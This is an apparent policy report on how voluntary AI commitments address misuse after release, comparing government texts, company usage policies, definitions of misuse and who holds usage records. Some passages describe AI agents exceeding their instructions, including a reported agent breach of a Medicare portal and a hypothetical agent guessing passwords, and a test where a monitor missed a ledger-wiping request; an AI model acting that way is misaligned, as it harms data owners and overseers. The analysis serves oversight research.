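# Enforcing voluntary AI commitments on misuse after a model is released

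## What AI companies have promised about misuse after release

A voluntary AI commitment is a public promise by an AI company that is not required by law. Since 2023, the largest AI companies have made several such promises to governments about their most capable models. Most of the wording covers what a company does before it releases a model, such as testing it for dangerous abilities. A smaller part covers what happens after release, when anyone can use the model and some people use it for fraud, hacking or worse.

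### From developer to user

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that companies build into many products. The same model may draft contracts in one product and answer questions about lost parcels in another. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were well-known examples when companies made the first promises in 2023.

Two other companies often stand between the developer, which trains and releases a model, and the user who types a request. A cloud host rents out the computers the model runs on, and a deployer uses the model in a product or service. Suppose a small firm sells a writing assistant to estate agents, and a customer uses it to write messages that trick house buyers into paying their deposits into the wrong account. The developer's usage policy, its published rules on what people may not do with its models, forbids fraud. But the developer's contract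 is with the small firm, the requests run on a third company's machines, and perhaps only the small firm knows the customer's name. A single company can also fill all three roles. Google trains models, runs a cloud business and sells its own products.

The fraud in this example is misuse, which for now can mean any use of a model for a purpose that the developer's rules or the law forbid. Finding misuse requires post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and examining evidence of how people use a model after its release and what effects that use has.

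How much a developer can monitor depends on how it released the model. A hosted model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, so every request could in principle be inspected. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that make up the model, and run it on their own machines. Its developer does not see those users' requests and cannot close their accounts or recall the copies. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a 2023 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Ee and O'Brien noted that Meta let users download and modify some of its most advanced models, while most of the other companies that had made promises were more reluctant to do so, and some cited misuse as a reason.

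### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced eight commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The document addresses misuse mainly under red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies promised to red-team for misuse among other dangers, and to support research on making models more robust against it.

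The companies promised less about what they would do after release than before it. They said they would offer bounties or prizes to outsiders who reported weaknesses, and work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about attempts to get round safeguards. They would also publish reports on each significant new model, including its suitable and unsuitable uses, and develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images with an identifier of the service or model, though not necessarily of the user. These measures could help people deal with misuse, but no company promised to monitor how customers used its models or to act against customers who misused them.

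Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the drafters' examples of that frontier were GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2. The bounties and the reports therefore did not extend to the models people were using when the commitments were announced. The word "current" is ambiguous. If it means the frontier of July 2023, these commitments cover nearly every leading model since then, but if the frontier moves, they don't cover a new model that is slightly weaker than a rival's.

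In September 2023 the administration published a second version for further companies, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. It covered models more powerful than the best model the signing company had produced. That wording reaches companies well behind the frontier, which the July wording did not. It still leaves out the smaller and cheaper models that a company sells beside its flagship, which may be all a fraudster needs. The September version also added that red-teaming and information sharing had to be consistent with privacy law, other regulations and "contractual obligations". Because a company helps write its own contracts, it can partly widen this exception for itself. The text acknowledges that actors' responsibilities depend on their role in the chain, but it does not specify which responsibilities belong to which role.

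### The G7 code and its Action 2

The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, addressed misuse after release more directly in October 2023. Its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for developers and describes itself as voluntary guidance and a "living document". Under Action 2, organisations should identify and mitigate vulnerabilities and, "where appropriate", incidents and "patterns of misuse, after deployment ...".

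In the heading, "where appropriate" comes after vulnerabilities and before misuse, so a developer that follows the heading always deals with flaws in its model but deals with misuse only when appropriate. The G7 governments did not say who decides this, or on what grounds. The word "appropriate" appears five times in the heading and the explanatory paragraph beneath it.

The code defines neither "misuse" nor "pattern", though two other passages hint at what misuse means. In the preamble, the governments tell organisations not to release systems in ways that promote "criminal misuse". This suggests that misuse is broader than crime, since otherwise the word "criminal" would add nothing. Under Action 3, developers publish the domains of appropriate and inappropriate use for each system. If misuse means use outside the appropriate domains, each developer writes the definition by which others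 will judge it, and a developer that lists few inappropriate uses will have little misuse to report.

"Pattern" is even less clear, because there are no hints about what it means. One account that sends a hundred fraudulent requests might be a pattern, and so might a hundred accounts that send one each, though a developer would need quite different methods to notice each. A single request for help with a biological weapon is presumably not a pattern, yet most people would want a developer to act on it first. The explanatory paragraph adds to the difficulty because it says organisations should monitor for "misuse" and take "appropriate action", without mentioning patterns. A developer could follow the heading and ignore isolated cases, or follow the paragraph and look for all of them, and truthfully say in either case that it was following Action 2.

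The verbs are also vague. The governments do not say how hard a developer must look to "identify" misuse, and "mitigate" could mean anything from sending a warning email to withdrawing the model. They do not distinguish between hosted and open-weight models, although the developer of an open-weight model could do very little of what Action 2 describes. They also set no end date, and copies of an open-weight model may stay in use long after the developer has lost interest in it.

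Some other actions also apply after release. Under Action 4, developers work towards sharing reports of incidents and of attempts to get round safeguards, and share relevant information with public authorities "as appropriate". Action 7 repeats the American idea of marking generated content with an identifier of the model, and again the mark need not identify the user.

More exact wording was available at the time in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, guidance that the UK government issued for its AI summit in autumn 2023. It advises developers to monitor and log the inputs to their systems so that they can audit and investigate after a compromise. It also says outsiders should be able to report "unaddressed misuse opportunities", meaning methods of causing harm with a model that nobody has yet dealt with. The logging advice is more about attacks on the system than about customers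 who defraud third parties, but an inspector could check whether a developer keeps logs. No company had to adopt these recommendations.

### Seoul and Dumfries House

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are more demanding than the G7 code, but they mostly address severe risks rather than everyday misuse. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on how it finds and limits severe risks from its most advanced general-purpose models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers. The UK government's press release gave misuse by bad actors as an example of a risk the frameworks would examine. The word "misuse" appears once in the commitments themselves, in a provision that companies assessing risk should consider how well their safeguards reduce the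 dangers of "foreseeable use and misuse". AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an unofficial copy of the text.

The Seoul text centres on thresholds. Each company sets out the point at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and promises in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below that point. A note at the end reads: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." Neither the White House texts nor the G7 code comes as close to requiring promises that a company could be seen to break.

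The promise to monitor how close a model comes to a risk threshold helps less with everyday misuse than it might. The companies choose the thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". A company could monitor them faithfully while thousands of people used its model to write fraudulent messages, as long as none of that amounted to a severe risk. The companies also promised to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public take part in assessing whether they keep to their frameworks. A company could keep that promise by saying that none of them take part.

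The newest and most general promise is the set of ten Dumfries House Principles on AI, which the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs discussions on international affairs, published on 4 December 2026. The principles grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held with AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September. Constantin (2026) reported in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that the foundation developed the text in confidential talks with the participants. *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development*, published by the New Statesman (Ghana) in 2026, prints all ten headings. The most relevant to misuse after release are that power "should not be unaccountable", that human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate", and that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design. None of the headings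 mentions misuse or monitoring after release.

According to Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), which relies here on reporting by Politico, the "practical implications" under the headings include that people should have a human to appeal to when AI plays a part in the gravest decisions, for instance in health or justice, and that children and vulnerable adults need special protection against manipulation. These duties concern how companies design and use AI rather than crimes that outsiders commit with a model.

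It is unclear which companies have committed to the Dumfries House Principles on AI. The Ditchley Foundation's announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), mentions participants from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon who contributed to the text, but does not list signatories. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC and calls several of these companies signatories, but adds that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The foundation wrote that its aim was "not to prescribe a regulatory system". In the announcement, Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, says that putting the principles into practice means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring systems as they evolve, and being ready to intervene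 when things go wrong.

### What an enforceable promise needs

A promise is enforceable if an outsider can show with evidence that the company broke it, and if breaking it leads to a consequence the company cannot refuse. Meeting these two conditions requires five things.

1. A named duty. It is clear which company has to do what, and at which point in the chain from developer to user.
2. A test that can be failed. Two people with the same facts would agree on whether the company did it.
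3. Evidence. Records exist from which someone could tell, months later, what the company knew and did.
4. Someone entitled to check. A person outside the company has a right to see those records.
5. A consequence. Something follows from a breach whether or not the company agrees to it.

In a hypothetical case under Action 2 of the G7 code, a developer that has publicly endorsed the code offers a hosted model. Over six weeks, forty accounts use the model to write messages impersonating a bank. The bank complains, and the developer closes only three of the accounts.

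The code creates a duty of sorts, because it addresses organisations that develop advanced AI systems and this developer has endorsed it. But if the accounts belong to a deployer's customers, the developer can argue that the deployer should have acted, and Action 2 does not settle which of them is right. The promise also lacks a clear test for whether it has been broken. The developer can reply that forty accounts among millions are not a pattern, that closing three was mitigation, or that going further was not appropriate, and the wording gives a critic no way to prove it wrong.

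The G7 governments only encourage organisations to keep "appropriate documentation of reported incidents". That might cover the bank's complaint but leave no record of accounts that the developer's own staff noticed and nobody reported. Outsiders have no right to check in either case. The governments undertook to develop proposals for monitoring tools that would help organisations "stay accountable", and they encouraged companies to set up ways of assessing themselves. The code sets out no consequences for breaking it, so any would have to come from elsewhere, such as consumer protection law or a contract.

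A narrower clause than Action 2 could require the developer to review, within five working days, every account that a bank reports for impersonation. The developer would also have to record its decision and the reason, keep the record for two years, open the records to a named auditor twice a year, and pay a fixed sum for each account it failed to review. Other people would know if the developer broke this clause, although it would cover only a tiny part of what Action 2 covers and would not test whether the developer decided well.

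### Why governments accept promises they cannot enforce

The most obvious reason for using voluntary commitments is speed. According to the White House text, the companies were making the July 2023 commitments "immediately". Ee and O'Brien record that five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety practices. Amazon, Meta and Inflection had made the same promises but were not in it. The Dumfries House text took less than three months. The White House presented its commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

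Voluntary promises can also cover companies in different countries more easily than a national law can. The companies that signed in Seoul included Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, as well as the large American developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese developer among the first sixteen signatories, which did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba. The promises apply only to companies that choose to make them, and the companies most willing to do so may be those that need them least.

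A law can require AI companies to monitor for misuse without specifying how, which weakens the argument that commitments should remain voluntary so that they can be flexible. The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, has argued that AI changes too quickly for Parliament to fix technical details such as thresholds and reporting formats in primary legislation. This is a fair point about monitoring, since a rule about particular warning signs could be out of date within months. The institute therefore proposed a narrow law that builds on the voluntary commitments and leaves the details to a competent authority.

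Putting commitments in writing also has some value. Thesis9 argues that campaigners, journalists and regulators can compare a company's conduct with the Dumfries House Principles if the company publicly welcomed them. This only works if the principles rule something out, and one of the ten headings, "Prudence at the frontier is common sense", rules out very little that a company would admit to doing.

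Critics doubt that companies should choose their own duties. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but argued that recent cyberattacks and threats to encryption show that companies cannot keep acting as if they alone decide what happens. Ee and O'Brien raised a different worry in 2023, that voluntary commitments might either help bring about regulation or hinder it. Legislators who believe that companies have already dealt with misuse have less reason to act.

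The best evidence for the critics comes from a promise that four major developers made at the UK's 2023 Bletchley Park summit to open their systems for testing before deployment. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. This promise was much firmer than Action 2, because the duty was fairly clear and the institute was best placed to know whether a company had given it access. But the promise had no deadline, so the three companies may only have been late. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible government department whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over access, the department replied that the agreements reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

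## Defining misuse so that two reviewers would agree

The G7 governments asked developers to deal with "patterns of misuse" without defining misuse. Until someone defines it, a company cannot detect it, count it or be blamed for ignoring it. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, 2025) reported that since February 2024 OpenAI had disrupted over 40 networks that violated its usage policies. That total depends on what OpenAI's policies prohibit as well as on how its users behave.

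Monitoring and training both depend on a definition of misuse. Someone has to decide which examples a monitor should flag. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), developers often filter training data to remove material relevant to forbidden requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse some of those requests. Critics who accuse a company of ignoring misuse also need a definition, because they have to show that what the company ignored was misuse.

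The definition must also specify what is being counted. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built at the company Reflection AI and tested on conversations divided into chunks, meaning distinct requests, actions or explanations. About 45% of the conversations contained a harmful chunk, but only about 21% of the labelled chunks were harmful. The researchers deliberately included many attacks, so neither figure describes ordinary use. Still, two honest companies with identical users could publish misuse rates that differ by a factor of two because one counted conversations and the other counted chunks.

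### Four ways to draw the line

The simplest test is based only on the content of the request and the model's answer, so two reviewers at least start from the same evidence. This is enough for some material. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids sexual content about minors even in fiction and role-play, so a reviewer who finds it doesn't need to ask why the user wanted it. In most other categories, content is a poor guide. A bank's security team that wants a sample phishing email for staff training may type the same words as a fraudster, and an attacker can split a job into ten requests that each look innocent.

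A second test is the user's intent. Evidence of intent includes the user's explanations, earlier requests and account history, and sometimes facts from outside the conversation. Explanations are unreliable because people who intend harm lie about it, and harmless users often don't give any. Intent alone is also too broad a test, since a fraudster who asks a model to translate a menu isn't misusing it.

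Alfano and colleagues narrowed the problem by sorting hacking techniques before considering intent. They treated purely defensive work, such as writing a software patch, as always harmless, and purely offensive work, such as releasing a worm or stealing passwords, as always harmful. Reviewers then had to consider purpose only for dual-use techniques, such as scanning a network, which both defenders and attackers use. This prevents many disagreements, but the sorting is open to dispute because professional testers steal passwords, with the client's permission, to show that a criminal could.

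Under an outcome test, misuse is use that leads to harm. The evidence comes from victims, banks and the police, often weeks later, and it may never show which model the culprit used. Reviewers would also overlook failed attempts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how the company banned accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The operators had built a website with copied and misattributed academic work and had hidden their Russian origins. They seem to have reached few people, so reviewers using an outcome test might not count this as misuse. Yet they might count a system owner's honest security test that accidentally takes a hospital's booking service offline. Outcomes are more useful for deciding how serious a case is than whether it is misuse.

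The last test compares the use with the product's intended purpose, as shown by what the maker has published. This works fairly well for a narrow product such as the estate agents' writing assistant, which is sold for describing houses and answering buyers. It works less well for a general-purpose model, because the developer sells it for writing of every kind and a scam letter is an ordinary use of its main ability. Even with a narrow product, a use can depart from the intended purpose without harming anyone, as when a customer writes a wedding speech with the estate agents' assistant.

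The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a related phrase, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from human behaviour that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider sets the intended purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so the phrase has the same weakness for a general-purpose model. Foreseeability helps to decide what a provider should prepare for, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether a particular account's use was misuse, because an attack is misuse even if nobody foresaw it.

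### What four companies forbid

Companies' usage policies mix all four tests in different ways. Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. The table compares these two with the December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy and the acceptable use policy that Meta attached to its open-weight Llama 4 models in April 2025.

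| Company | Cyberattacks | Influence operations | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Eight listed activities, among them looking for weaknesses without the system owner's permission, writing malware and denial-of-service attacks | Fake personas and outlets, hidden sponsorship, networks that conceal a common source, and tools for these | Lawful security work on one's own systems, with the owner's permission, or within a bug bounty or disclosure scheme |
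| OpenAI | One line against malicious or abusive cyber activity | Election interference, lobbying and large-scale campaign messaging | Some campaign-related uses, explained through examples |
| Google | Spam, phishing, malware and disruption of other people's services | Impersonation and misleading claims about democratic processes, if meant to deceive | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses, and uses whose public benefit outweighs the harm |
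| Meta | Malicious code, and anything else that could impair a website or computer system | Disinformation and fake online engagement, such as fake reviews | None for security testing |

On cyberattacks, reviewers would probably agree most often under Anthropic's wording, because it depends on the system owner's permission, which can be documented. "Malicious" and "abusive" in OpenAI's line require a judgement about motive. Google's exception for public benefit requires reviewers to weigh benefits against harms, and two careful people could weigh them differently. Meta's wording is broad enough to forbid a shop from testing whether its own website can handle the traffic from a busy sale. Meta presumably doesn't intend that, but the text contains no exemption for it.

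OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies on influence operations differ in substance as well as wording. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines banned campaigning as making or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, a definition that doesn't require deception. Anthropic's section on influence operations is about deception, whether political or commercial. If a candidate's staff use a model to write thousands of honest leaflets under the candidate's own name, they break OpenAI's rules but probably not Anthropic's. The two companies' totals for political misuse therefore can't be meaningfully compared without adjusting for this difference.

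Users can also breach a usage policy without attacking anyone. Anthropic forbids erotic chats, unauthorised use of its models' answers to train other models, and "sustained and needless" cruelty towards the models themselves. A company that reports one total for all policy violations may be counting these together with bank fraud.

### How the policies have changed since 2025

Anthropic has revised its rules on both categories twice. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) announced a new section on attacks against computers and networks, which took effect that September. The company also dropped its general ban on lobbying and campaign content after users complained that it hindered policy research and political writing. It kept narrower bans on deception, disruption of democratic processes and voter targeting.

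Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared Anthropic's September 2025 policy with its successor, which drops the ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data". From 12 November 2026, a campaign could use voters' profiles to write honest personal messages, which the old policy had banned, as long as it broke no other rule, such as the one on privacy.

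Other changes made the policy stricter or clearer. Anthropic now explicitly forbids planting material that misrepresents its origin in the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company had already prohibited networks of fake accounts and news sites, but had scattered the restrictions across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. Collecting them in one section should help reviewers even where it forbids nothing new, because reviewers who start from different sections can reach different answers about the same account.

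The 2025 policy let Anthropic restrict an account if it learned of a violation, and Rijo notes that suspicion is now enough. Anthropic also added warnings and limits as possible penalties. But the current policy says only that the company "may" take these steps, so Anthropic could do nothing about a suspected account without breaking its commitment.

OpenAI's policy on cyberattacks looks much the same as it did a year ago. The October 2025 version of its *Usage policies* already banned damaging or breaking into other people's systems, and it named malicious or abusive cyber activity as an example. Since 20 November, services that let other people use OpenAI's models directly have needed the company's approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). This rule does not cover apps that only use a model in their own features.

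Some customers also have different rules. Anthropic may write contracts with government customers that adapt its restrictions to their legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example, but keeps the bans on disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations. The same request for surveillance analysis could therefore be misuse from one customer and permitted from another, and an outside reviewer would need to see the contract to tell which.

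If a company promises a government that it will act on misuse, and misuse means whatever its own policy forbids, it can narrow the promise by editing the policy, even unintentionally. A company should be able to correct a bad rule, and Anthropic had a reasonable case for allowing more political writing. But a government could prevent unannounced changes by tying the promise to a dated version of the policy and requiring notice before the company removes anything from it. This would take little extra work, since Anthropic publishes a version history and OpenAI links to its previous text.

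### Dual use and verified access

Suppose someone gives a model a server's address and asks it to find a weakness that would let an outsider in. The server's owner might ask this to fix the weakness, and an intruder might ask it to break in. Because the request and the best answer are the same in both cases, a company that relies on a content test has to either refuse the owner or help the intruder. Asking about intent hardly helps, because the intruder will claim to be the owner.

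Anthropic's rule about permission gives reviewers firmer evidence to look for. The user could show a contract with the server's owner, or the terms of a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report weaknesses. An owner could show that they control the server by placing a file with an agreed code on it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an intruder with partial access might also be able to place the file, and a genuine contract may cover one server but not the one beside it. But two reviewers could at least examine the same document and compare it with the same server address.

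Few users will show a contract during a conversation, so some companies check people in advance. Under a verified-access programme, a user applies to the developer, shows who they are and what work they do, and gets a version of the service that blocks fewer requests. Anthropic has one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Its ordinary service may block some requests in these fields as they arrive, and the company states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation. This is sensible, because a filter that cannot detect permission will block a system's owners as well as intruders. For the same reason, a company should not count blocked requests as cases of misuse.

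Much of the programme's burden falls on people outside it. A large security firm can easily prove what it does, but a student, a volunteer who maintains free software or a small business that has just found an intruder in its network may not be able to. They have to wait for approval or use a weaker tool, while a determined attacker can turn to an open-weight model or try to steal a verified account. Applicants also have to tell the developer who they are, which some researchers have good reasons to avoid. Each programme has its own eligibility criteria, so the developer in effect decides who counts as a defender.

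Verification establishes facts about a person, but the rule is about permission to test a particular system. A verified tester who attacks a server their contract doesn't cover is still misusing the model. A developer could therefore ask verified users to record which systems they have permission to test, and reviewers could compare that record with what the model did. The record would also be useful to an intruder, so the developer would have to guard it well.

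### Misuse by a person and unauthorised acts by a model

Misuse has so far meant something a person does, but a model can also do harm that nobody asked for. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect a competitor's published prices, and the agent also guesses a password and copies the unpublished ones. Real agents have gone seriously beyond their instructions. In November 2026, the outlet Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal.

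The person in the pricing example did not misuse the model in any ordinary sense. Still, Anthropic makes users responsible for ensuring that agents they build or deploy follow its policy, including when those agents act through tools. This is somewhat reasonable, because users choose what an agent can access and may be the only people able to stop it. But it also lets a developer record a fault in its model as a violation by its customer.

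The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Closing a fraudster's account stops that fraudster for a while. The model that guessed passwords for the person who wanted prices may do the same for the next customer even if that person's account is closed, so the developer has to correct the model or limit its access.

Promises often don't separate misuse by a person from error by a model, because the harm looks the same to the victim and the evidence is in the same logs. The G7 governments put vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse into a single action, and an "incident" could be either a person's crime or a model's error. Monitors can also combine the two. Alfano and colleagues built one that checks for both harmful requests and harmful behaviour by the model, although they tested it on user-directed misuse.

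A reviewer can separate misuse from model failure by recording who directed the harmful act. If the user asked for the act, or foresaw it and let it continue, the user misused the model. If an outsider hid instructions in a web page that the agent read (prompt injection), the outsider misused the model and the user may also be a victim. If nobody directed the act, it belongs in a separate count of model failures. Some cases will stay uncertain, particularly when a user gives a vague order such as "get the data however you can". A reviewer could treat that as misuse if the user knew that the only remaining way was forbidden.

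### How often reviewers disagree

Companies reveal little about how consistently their own staff apply these policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclosed and found an average of about 41 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The subjects companies were most opaque about included how their models are used after release and the effects of that use.

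The best evidence on disagreement in this area concerns AI reviewers. To label more than a million chunks of conversation, Alfano and colleagues turned their cyber policy into a fixed flowchart of questions and had a language model answer them. When the model was uncertain, it either answered more specific questions or followed both branches. It labelled a chunk harmful or harmless only if every outcome it could reach agreed, and otherwise left the chunk unlabelled.

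This is a good way to find where a policy is unclear, because each unlabelled chunk points to a question the policy leaves open. The researchers left these chunks out of their evaluation, so their accuracy figures apply only to cases the AI judge found clear. Reviewers in a real dispute would spend much of their time on the unclear cases.

The same researchers gave three language models one policy prompt and had them score 1,000 harmful requests about known attack techniques. At the stricter of two settings, GLM-5.3 Flash flagged 62.2% of the requests and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash flagged 52.7%, so they disagreed on at least 95 requests, and probably more. The researchers set each model's cut-off separately, so part of the gap may come from differences in caution rather than in how the models interpreted the policy.

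In another test, a user told an agent to run a "sanitization pass" while taking a billing system out of service. The agent was to overwrite a financial ledger with random data so that nobody could recover it. The researchers' own monitor raised an alert, but Kimi K3, the third language model, did not. Wiping a retired database can be routine work, and the wording made it easier to see this request that way. A written rule could require monitors to check whether the owner had authorised permanently destroying those records, so that neither would have to rely on the request's tone.

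A company could easily measure agreement among its human reviewers by giving two of them the same sample of conversations without letting them confer. But because misuse is rare, a high overall agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose two reviewers read 1,000 conversations and each marks 20 as misuse, with only 10 in common. They would give the same answer on 980 conversations, or 98%, but agree on only a third of the 30 that either of them marked.

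Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. The formula is κ = (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of items on which the reviewers agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Here p is 0.98. Two people who each marked 2% of conversations at random would agree on 0.02² + 0.98² of them, so e is about 0.961. Kappa is therefore about 0.49, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A government that wants to know how well a company's reviewers agree should ask for kappa, or for the 10 out of 30, rather than the 98%.

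### A worked definition for covert influence operations

OpenAI describes covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway public opinion or political outcomes without revealing the true identity or intentions of the people behind them. That is a fair description, but reviewers would struggle to apply it, because intentions are hard to see and almost everyone in politics conceals some of theirs. A narrower definition could leave intentions out:

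> A user commits covert influence misuse by using a model to prepare or distribute material on public affairs, for the public or officials, under a false source. A source is false if the named author does not exist or did not approve the material, or if outlets or accounts that appear independent are under common control. Material that clearly discloses its real source or is plainly satire does not count.

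The reviewer does not have to decide whether the material is true, whether anyone believed it or which government paid for it. One prepared item is enough, so there is no argument about what makes a pattern. Three cases should be easy:

- A user asks for forty invented residents of a town, each with a name, a job and a comment against a new reservoir, to post as their own views. This is misuse, even if the comments are accurate and nobody reads them.
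- A candidate's staff ask for a leaflet that carries the candidate's name. This is not misuse under the definition, although a company could forbid it under another rule.
- A researcher asks how a known propaganda network ran its accounts. This is not misuse, because the researcher is preparing nothing for publication under a false source.

Harder cases need a rule each, which the company should write down before its reviewers meet them:

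- A consultant drafts a newspaper article for a mayor to sign. *Rule: approval by the named author makes the source genuine.* Ghostwriting is common, so the reviewer assumes approval unless there is evidence against it, such as a request to imitate the mayor without the mayor's knowledge.
- A dissident writes under a pen name. *Rule: one pen name for one real author is allowed, but a second that supports the first on the same subject is not.* Some dissidents may have good reasons to use two names, and the rule would treat them unfairly. The alternative is to ask reviewers to decide which causes deserve protection.
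- A charity asks for 200 versions of a letter to members of parliament. *Rule: it is allowed if real supporters choose to send the letters, and misuse if the charity sends them under names whose owners have not agreed.* The conversation may not show which is happening. The reviewer then records the case as undetermined and asks the charity, and the company reports undetermined cases separately from its count of misuse.

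Under this definition, the misattributed academic work alone would probably count as misuse by the people behind the International Burke Institute, if they used the model to prepare or distribute it. A state broadcaster that publishes falsehoods under its own name would not be committing misuse, and neither would an operator who wrote every fake profile by hand and used the model only to research the reservoir. A company that wanted to forbid these uses would need further rules, and those rules would have hard cases too.

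## Who can see how a model is used, and who should watch

A reviewer can't apply a definition of misuse without records. If someone asks a model to write objections to a reservoir from forty invented residents, the reviewer needs the request, the model's answer, the identity of the person who asked, and ideally some evidence of what happened to the objections. One company is unlikely to have all of this. In the estate agents' example, the cloud company and the small firm each hold part of it, and a house buyer's bank may be the first to hear that money has gone missing.

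### Five routes from a model to a user

Who holds these records depends largely on how the person reached the model. The table compares five routes under terms that large AI and cloud companies had published by November 2026. A deployer's software uses a programming interface, or API, to send requests to a model and receive answers.

| Route | Who can read requests and answers | Who knows the user | Who may learn the result | How long the content lasts |
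|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own chat product | The developer | The developer, through the account | The developer, if the user mentions it | For Claude, up to 30 days after the user deletes it, with exceptions |
| Developer's API | The developer and the deployer | The deployer | The deployer, through complaints | Usually up to 30 days at the developer |
| Resale through a cloud company | The cloud company and the deployer, and sometimes the developer | The deployer | The deployer, through complaints | From nothing to 90 days, depending on the model and contract |
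| Zero-retention contract | The customer, and automated filters as each request arrives | The customer | The customer | The developer stores only exceptions, such as flagged sessions |
| Downloaded open weights | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model, and any victims | As long as that person chooses |

A developer sees the most about how its model is used through its own chat product, although an account may be under a false name. Anthropic commits in *How long do you store my data?* to removing a deleted conversation from its storage within 30 days. It may keep chats for up to five years if the user lets it train on them. Fraudsters can therefore reduce how long the evidence is kept by opting out of training and deleting their chats, unless a monitor flags them first.

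Through the API, the developer sees the same kind of content but usually knows only who the deployer is. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain requests, answers and labels from automated filters. Anthropic's pages describe its retention policy inconsistently. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company will delete API content within 30 days, while *API and data retention* says it will not keep conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. An inspector who found no logs could not tell from these pages whether any should have existed. Anthropic lets deployers send it profiles of their end customers, which could help it distinguish one dishonest customer from a dishonest deployer.

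Cloud resale is more complicated because the terms differ between models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells access to many developers' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data retention* says the company keeps all requests to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and the answers, for up to 30 days. AWS staff may review them, but Anthropic does not receive them. AWS keeps nothing for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that for OpenAI's hosted models, the company keeps only the traffic that an automated filter has flagged. Amazon customers can also buy Claude through a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic handles the stored data itself.

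These arrangements also change quickly. In April 2026 AWS stored no Bedrock requests and shared at most anonymised statistics with developers. When Fable 5 launched in June, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers had to let AWS send their requests and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days. By November AWS had stopped sharing content and was doing the reviews itself. Someone investigating a Bedrock customer would have found no stored requests in April, but would have needed to ask Anthropic in June and AWS in November.

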